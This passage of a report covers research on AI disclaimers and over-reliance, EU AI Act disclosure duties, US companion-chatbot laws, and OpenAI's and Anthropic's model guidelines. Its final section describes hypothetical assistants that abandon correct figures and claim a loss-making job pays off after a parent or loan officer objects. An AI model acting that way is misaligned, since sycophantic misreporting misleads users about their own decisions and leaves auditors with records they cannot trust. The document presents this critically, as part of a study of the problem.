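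Forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased recommendations. In the hiring experiment described earlier, people gave an initial answer every time, but showing them the AI's reasoning still made them agree with it more often.

More recent evidence suggests that deciding first can also make people use good advice more. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people in Britain two puzzles, each with a wrong answer that tempts most people. One was the bat-and-ball problem. In its usual form, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants had no help, some could click on ready-made questions to ChatGPT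 from the start, and some could do so only after a chance to answer alone.

| | Correct answers | Average number of questions to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 33% | – |
| Help from the start | 49% | 0.63 |
| Help after a first answer | 67% | 1.33 |

The last group got 38 percent right on their first attempt, so most of their advantage came afterwards. Hussein Keke and colleagues suggest that giving an answer first makes people notice when the AI contradicts it. But this group also saw each puzzle twice, so some participants may have found the mistake just by looking again. A group with two attempts and no AI would show how much of the gain came from the second look.

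ChatGPT's answers were always right in this experiment, so consulting it more could only help. The experiment therefore didn't test whether people who answer first are better at rejecting wrong advice. The parent could still benefit from answering first. If they estimate the childcare cost at $6,500 before seeing the assistant's figure of $5,200, they have a reason to ask why the figures differ, and may discover that the assistant left out the school holidays.

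### Time, attention and repetition

All of these designs take time. A 30-second wait is tolerable for a dozen meals, but someone who consults an assistant 50 times a day would lose 25 minutes. The display of alternative analyses discussed earlier added more than two minutes to each review. Such delays may be reasonable for a medical decision and far too long for a dinner recipe.

More information can also lead people to reject good advice. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with an AI's help. In two experiments with 944 people in total, some participants also saw a second opinion on every review. They followed the AI less both when it was wrong and when it was right, so their accuracy did not clearly change, and they took longer. It made no difference whether the second opinion was described as coming from a person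 or another AI. The main problem was that the second opinion often contradicted the AI when the AI was right.

In a third experiment, 336 people could ask for a second opinion instead of always seeing one. This avoided the extra time, but the overall effect on reliance was similar. Among people who asked at least once, over-reliance fell without a clear rise in under-reliance, though only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. People who chose to ask may have been more careful to begin with.

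Most experiments are too short to show people getting used to a notice, so the closest evidence on repetition comes from studies of advice and alerts. Wolczynski and colleagues found that confident participants accepted less of the AI's advice as the session went on, although all of it was sound. They also cite research showing that doctors accept fewer computer alerts when they receive many. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports behavioural signs of habituation among people reviewing code with AI, whose approval rates changed gradually rather than suddenly.

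The evidence on AI disclaimers themselves is weak. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, attributes their failure partly to habituation, based on a survey of 52 people who each rated about ten short texts. The disclaimer's position made no significant difference to how much people said it influenced them. But people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 3.2 to 3.4 for those who saw one, so the ratings are poor evidence of what anyone noticed. The survey was also too short to measure habituation. Some respondents took a disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest and trusted it more, a finding that deserves a proper test.

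If people do stop reading familiar notices, showing fewer could alert users to more wrong answers. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong. If every answer had a notice and users read 20 percent of the notices, they would see notices on two of the wrong answers. Suppose the developer instead puts notices on only the 20 least reliable answers, including eight of the wrong ones, and users read half of them. Users would then see notices on four wrong answers while reading ten notices instead of 20. The selective policy would alert users to more wrong answers as long as they read more than a quarter of its notices.

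That calculation leaves out the two wrong answers that had no notice. Users who have learned to expect a notice on doubtful answers may assume an answer without one is safe, and check those two less carefully than if the assistant had never shown notices.

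## What laws and developers' guidelines require

The law requires few of the disclosures discussed so far. Most current rules require companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. The EU's AI Act will also require some systems to come with information about their accuracy and to help professionals stay aware of automation bias, but not before December 2027.

| Rule | Who has the duty | Who benefits | What it requires | Applies from |
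|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider of a high-risk system | Organisation that uses it | Instructions covering accuracy and limitations | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(b) | Provider of a high-risk system | People who oversee it | Help in staying aware of automation bias | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Provider of an interactive system | Anyone who interacts with it | Notice that it is an AI, unless obvious | August 2026 |
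| California, SB 243 | Operator of a companion chatbot | Users, especially minors | Notice that it is an AI, and break reminders for minors | January 2026 |
| New York, 2025 law | Operator of a companion chatbot | Users | Notice that it is not human | November 2025 |
| New York, S9051B | Companion chatbot companies | Minors | No "unsafe" features, including flattery | January 2027 |

### What providers must tell organisations

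Under the AI Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. If a bank buys a loan model, the developer is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Articles 13 and 14 apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in credit scoring, education or asylum decisions. They would not normally cover a general chatbot that advises a parent about a job offer.

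These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for systems in listed sensitive fields and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The current text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires a high-risk system to come with instructions that state its purpose, its tested accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. When appropriate, the instructions must also cover how the system performs for particular groups of people.

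Article 13 of the EU AI Act could give deployers details that people can act on. If a developer knew that its tissue classifier failed on images with a nearly even mix of cells, it would have to tell the hospital. But Article 13 does not require anyone to show that fact beside the image while a doctor is deciding. Article 14 partly fills this gap by requiring that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limitations.

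Article 26(11) of the EU AI Act separately requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. A bank would have to tell a loan applicant that it had used such a system, but this duty alone would not require it to tell her that the model might have approved her if she had gone to a different university.

### The duty to keep people aware of automation bias

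Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable overseers to stay aware that they may rely on a system's output automatically or too much. This duty applies particularly to systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions.

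The EU AI Act's provision on automation bias is a rare legal requirement to disclose user biases. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. They also point out that the Act names no other bias, although people sometimes trust an algorithm too little.

Laux and Ruschemeier object that the duty falls on the provider even though the deployer controls many of the causes of automation bias. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but a bank that deploys the system decides how many applications a loan officer handles each day, what training the officer receives and whether anyone reviews the decisions. An officer with two minutes per application may accept the model's recommendation however well the provider has explained automation bias.

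Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read it together with Article 14, so that deployers also have to address the causes of automation bias that they control. This is plausible, since an officer with no time to check the model's advice hardly has the necessary support, but the text does not settle the matter.

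A breach would also be hard to prove, because awareness is a state of mind. A provider might argue that it did enough by mentioning automation bias in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier respond that Article 14 requires effective oversight, so the measures have to work. If overseers still rely too heavily on the system, that could count as evidence of a breach.

One wrong approval doesn't show that a loan officer over-relied on the AI, since careful people make mistakes too. Repeating the officer's work in an experiment to find out would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine what the people overseeing the AI were told, or look for time stamps that suggest they weren't paying attention.

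It may also be unclear what the right decision was. Suppose a hiring tool selects four of ten men and three of ten women for interview. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, below the provider's fairness threshold of 80 percent. An overseer who approves the list may have accepted it without thinking, or may have examined it and judged it fair. The threshold can't be used to determine which of these happened, because the overseer has to apply EU discrimination law, which relies less on such statistics.

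Over-reliance should be easier to prove where right answers exist. A hospital could include fictional cases with known answers in its doctors' training. If the doctors accepted 35 out of 50 wrong AI recommendations, their true rate of over-reliance would probably be between 56 and 81 percent. This would show that the hospital's oversight was weak, but not that over-reliance caused a particular patient's misdiagnosis.

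Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to tell overseers that automation bias exists. The experiments on awareness training showed that such information can make people reject more good advice without clearly reducing how much bad advice they accept. The law could even encourage this, because a provider that wants to prove it complied has a reason to make overseers sceptical, while the deployer and the people affected by its decisions are harmed when overseers reject sound recommendations.

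Much therefore depends on harmonised standards, the technical specifications intended to help companies comply with the Act. When Laux and Ruschemeier wrote in 2025, European standards bodies had not published any measures for raising awareness of automation bias. They propose that the standards refer to the latest research and perhaps include a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias might be the best measure, but doubt that legislators would require such costly tests for every high-risk system. A test would need to count the good recommendations that overseers reject as well as the bad ones they accept.

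Some decision-support systems may avoid these duties entirely, because the Act lets providers decide for themselves that a system in a sensitive field poses no significant risk. They can do so, for example, if the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that people may over-rely on such a system anyway. The hiring experiment supports their concern, since deciding first did not prevent over-reliance.

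### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Article 50(1) covers far more systems, including ordinary chatbots, and has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list avoiding over-reliance among the rule's purposes.

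Labelling advice as AI-generated is unlikely to reduce its influence much, because in the experiments discussed earlier, people who knew that advice came from an AI were influenced about as much as those who did not. A label can still help prevent deception, which is another purpose of Article 50. Someone who believes they are writing to a human financial adviser may assume that the adviser has professional duties and can lose a licence.

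According to the guidelines, one prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough. Providers will probably need to repeat it in riskier settings, such as financial, legal or health advice, and where users may become emotionally dependent. The Commission also wants providers to avoid "banner blindness", where people stop noticing a message they see too often. People who read the notice would learn only that the adviser is an AI, not how accurate it is or whether it is agreeing with them too readily.

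The meaning of "obvious" was unclear while the Act was still a draft. In workshops reported in *Transparent AI Disclosure Obligations* (El Ali, Puttur Venkatraj and colleagues, 2024), 16 researchers, designers and engineers raised 149 questions about the draft's disclosure rules, including who decides whether the context is obvious enough. The guidelines require the provider to assess and demonstrate this, and they allow the exception only if an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt.

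The Commission gives the example of a diagnostic assistant that only trained health professionals use. It also excludes background decision-support systems that show a result but don't allow interaction. Many professional tools in this field therefore need no AI notice. Their users lose little, since radiologists already know when they are using an AI. They do need the information about errors that Article 13 covers, but they will not have a right to it for at least another year.

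Agents have additional duties. If the parent's agent itself emails the employer, the guidelines require it to disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. It should also identify itself as an AI to the parent at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation. This part of the guidelines does not require it to tell the parent that it has added a request for a week's delay, so the employer could receive a properly labelled email containing a request the parent doesn't know about.

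### Companion chatbots in California and New York

State laws on companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and company, deal mainly with deception, self-harm and the protection of children. California's governor approved SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). The California Senate Judiciary Committee explains that operators must tell users the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is an AI, and at least every three hours it must repeat this and suggest a break.

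According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, operators must also warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for minors and publish their procedures for responding to users who mention suicide or self-harm. None of these disclosures concerns sycophancy. A reminder every three hours may interrupt a very long session, but Cheng and colleagues found that an eight-turn conversation could affect how people judged a quarrel.

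New York passed a similar law in 2025. WSKG (2025) reports that companies must tell users that a companion chatbot is not a person, and must direct anyone who mentions suicide to a crisis hotline. The law was in effect by that November, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025).

In October 2026, New York's governor signed a stricter law, S9051B, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It prohibits companion chatbots from using a dozen kinds of "unsafe" feature with anyone under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The state attorney general can sue developers that break the law, and penalties could include damages or shutting down the chatbot. Companies must use several methods of checking age to identify minors (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

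The law firm Fox Rothschild's summary of the prohibited features lists flattery, sycophancy, and outputs that suggest the AI is human or present something as its personal opinion. The original bill, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), prohibited flattery and sycophancy only where the chatbot gave them priority over the user's safety. If Fox Rothschild's summary is complete, the final ban is broader.

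A ban avoids the main weakness of a warning, which is that users must correct for the assistant's behaviour themselves. But to enforce the ban, the attorney general will have to distinguish flattery from praise that a teenager deserves. A developer might also comply by making the chatbot so noncommittal that it withholds useful criticism as well as praise.

California also now requires more than notices to protect minors. Levy reports that a law signed in September 2026 requires chatbot developers to assess the risks their models pose to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the new measures also include limits on chatbot sessions. For adults, both states still rely mainly on notices that the chatbot is not human.

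### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how the companies want their models to behave. Both companies revise these documents. The table compares the October 2025 Model Spec with the January 2026 constitution.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Express it when it should affect what the user does, allowing for the stakes | Be calibrated and open about confidence |
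| Hidden reasoning | Users may see a summary but not the full text | Reasoning should reflect what really led to the answer |
| Sycophancy | Don't change position just to agree with the user | Don't flatter users or be sycophantic |
| Autonomy | Don't steer users towards an agenda of the assistant's own | Encourage independent thinking and respect users' own conclusions |
| Dependence | Don't encourage isolation or emotional reliance | Don't encourage reliance that users would not endorse on reflection |
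| Users' own biases | No general duty to mention them | No general duty to mention them |

OpenAI says it doesn't show users the full text of hidden reasoning because it may contain material that breaks the company's rules and because competitors could benefit from it. Anthropic's document instead addresses whether the reasoning is faithful, and faithfulness alone does not entitle users to read it.

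Under OpenAI's guidance on sycophancy, when a question has an objective answer, the facts in the assistant's reply should not depend on how the user phrases the question. Outside researchers can test this rule by sending the same question with and without the user's opinion. AISI ran similar experiments on phrasing, but on matters without a clear factual answer, so the results do not show whether models break the rule.

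Neither company asks its assistant to routinely tell users that people tend to over-rely on AI. Both instead try to change how the assistant behaves. The constitution does ask Claude to volunteer information that a user would probably want, which could sometimes include information about the user's own bias. The bookkeeper would presumably want to know that she abandons correct answers about foreign purchases. But a chatbot with no record of her decisions could only give her a general warning, and such warnings have not worked well.

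These documents state what the companies intend, but models do not always follow them. A company could make its commitment easier to judge by publishing how often its model abandons a correct answer when the user objects.

### A recommendation that changes after an objection

Suppose the assistant tells the parent that extra childcare would cost $6,300 a year and the promotion would bring in $6,000 after tax. The assistant recommends declining if money is the main concern. The parent replies that they are sure they would come out ahead, and the assistant now recommends accepting, saying the family would be better off.

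None of the laws described above would clearly require the assistant to explain this change. Article 50 requires that the parent be told the assistant is an AI, and the rules on high-risk systems and minors don't apply. Under both companies' guidelines, the assistant should not have changed its claim about the money just to agree with the parent, but it might have had a legitimate reason to change its recommendation.

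| Why the recommendation changed | What the assistant should tell the parent |
|---|---|
| It checked its figures and found a mistake | Which figure was wrong, and the new total |
| It inferred that the parent wants the job despite the cost | The costs are the same, but it is now giving more weight to the parent's career |
| The parent objected, and nothing else changed | It was wrong to change its answer, and the family would still lose about $300 a year |

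Honesty requires the assistant to give the real reason. In the last case, it also has to withdraw its claim that the family would gain money, because its own figures show a loss. Adding a note that the answer changed after an objection would leave that claim in place.

Respecting the parent's autonomy means leaving the decision to them. They may reasonably accept a loss of $300 a year for a job they want, and the assistant does not have to keep arguing. But agreeing that the job pays for itself would not respect their autonomy, because they can't decide whether it is worth $300 a year if they don't know they are losing that money. If they say they have made up their mind and only want encouragement, the assistant can encourage them without pretending that the costs have changed.

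Safety can require more persistence. One clear statement is enough when $300 is at stake, but if the user rejects a warning about running a generator in an attached garage, the assistant should repeat it. The user's autonomy counts for less in that case, particularly if other people live in the house.

Accountability matters most when the decision affects someone else. Suppose a bank's assistant recommends rejecting a loan, the loan officer objects without giving a reason, and the assistant switches to approval. If the bank saves only the final recommendation, its records will show that the officer and the assistant agreed. An auditor could then mistake one judgment in favour of the loan for two independent ones.

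A reminder about automation bias would not help here, because the assistant deferred to the officer rather than the reverse. The AI Act also requires record-keeping for high-risk systems, but the records would show the problem only if they included the first recommendation, the objection and the reason for the change.
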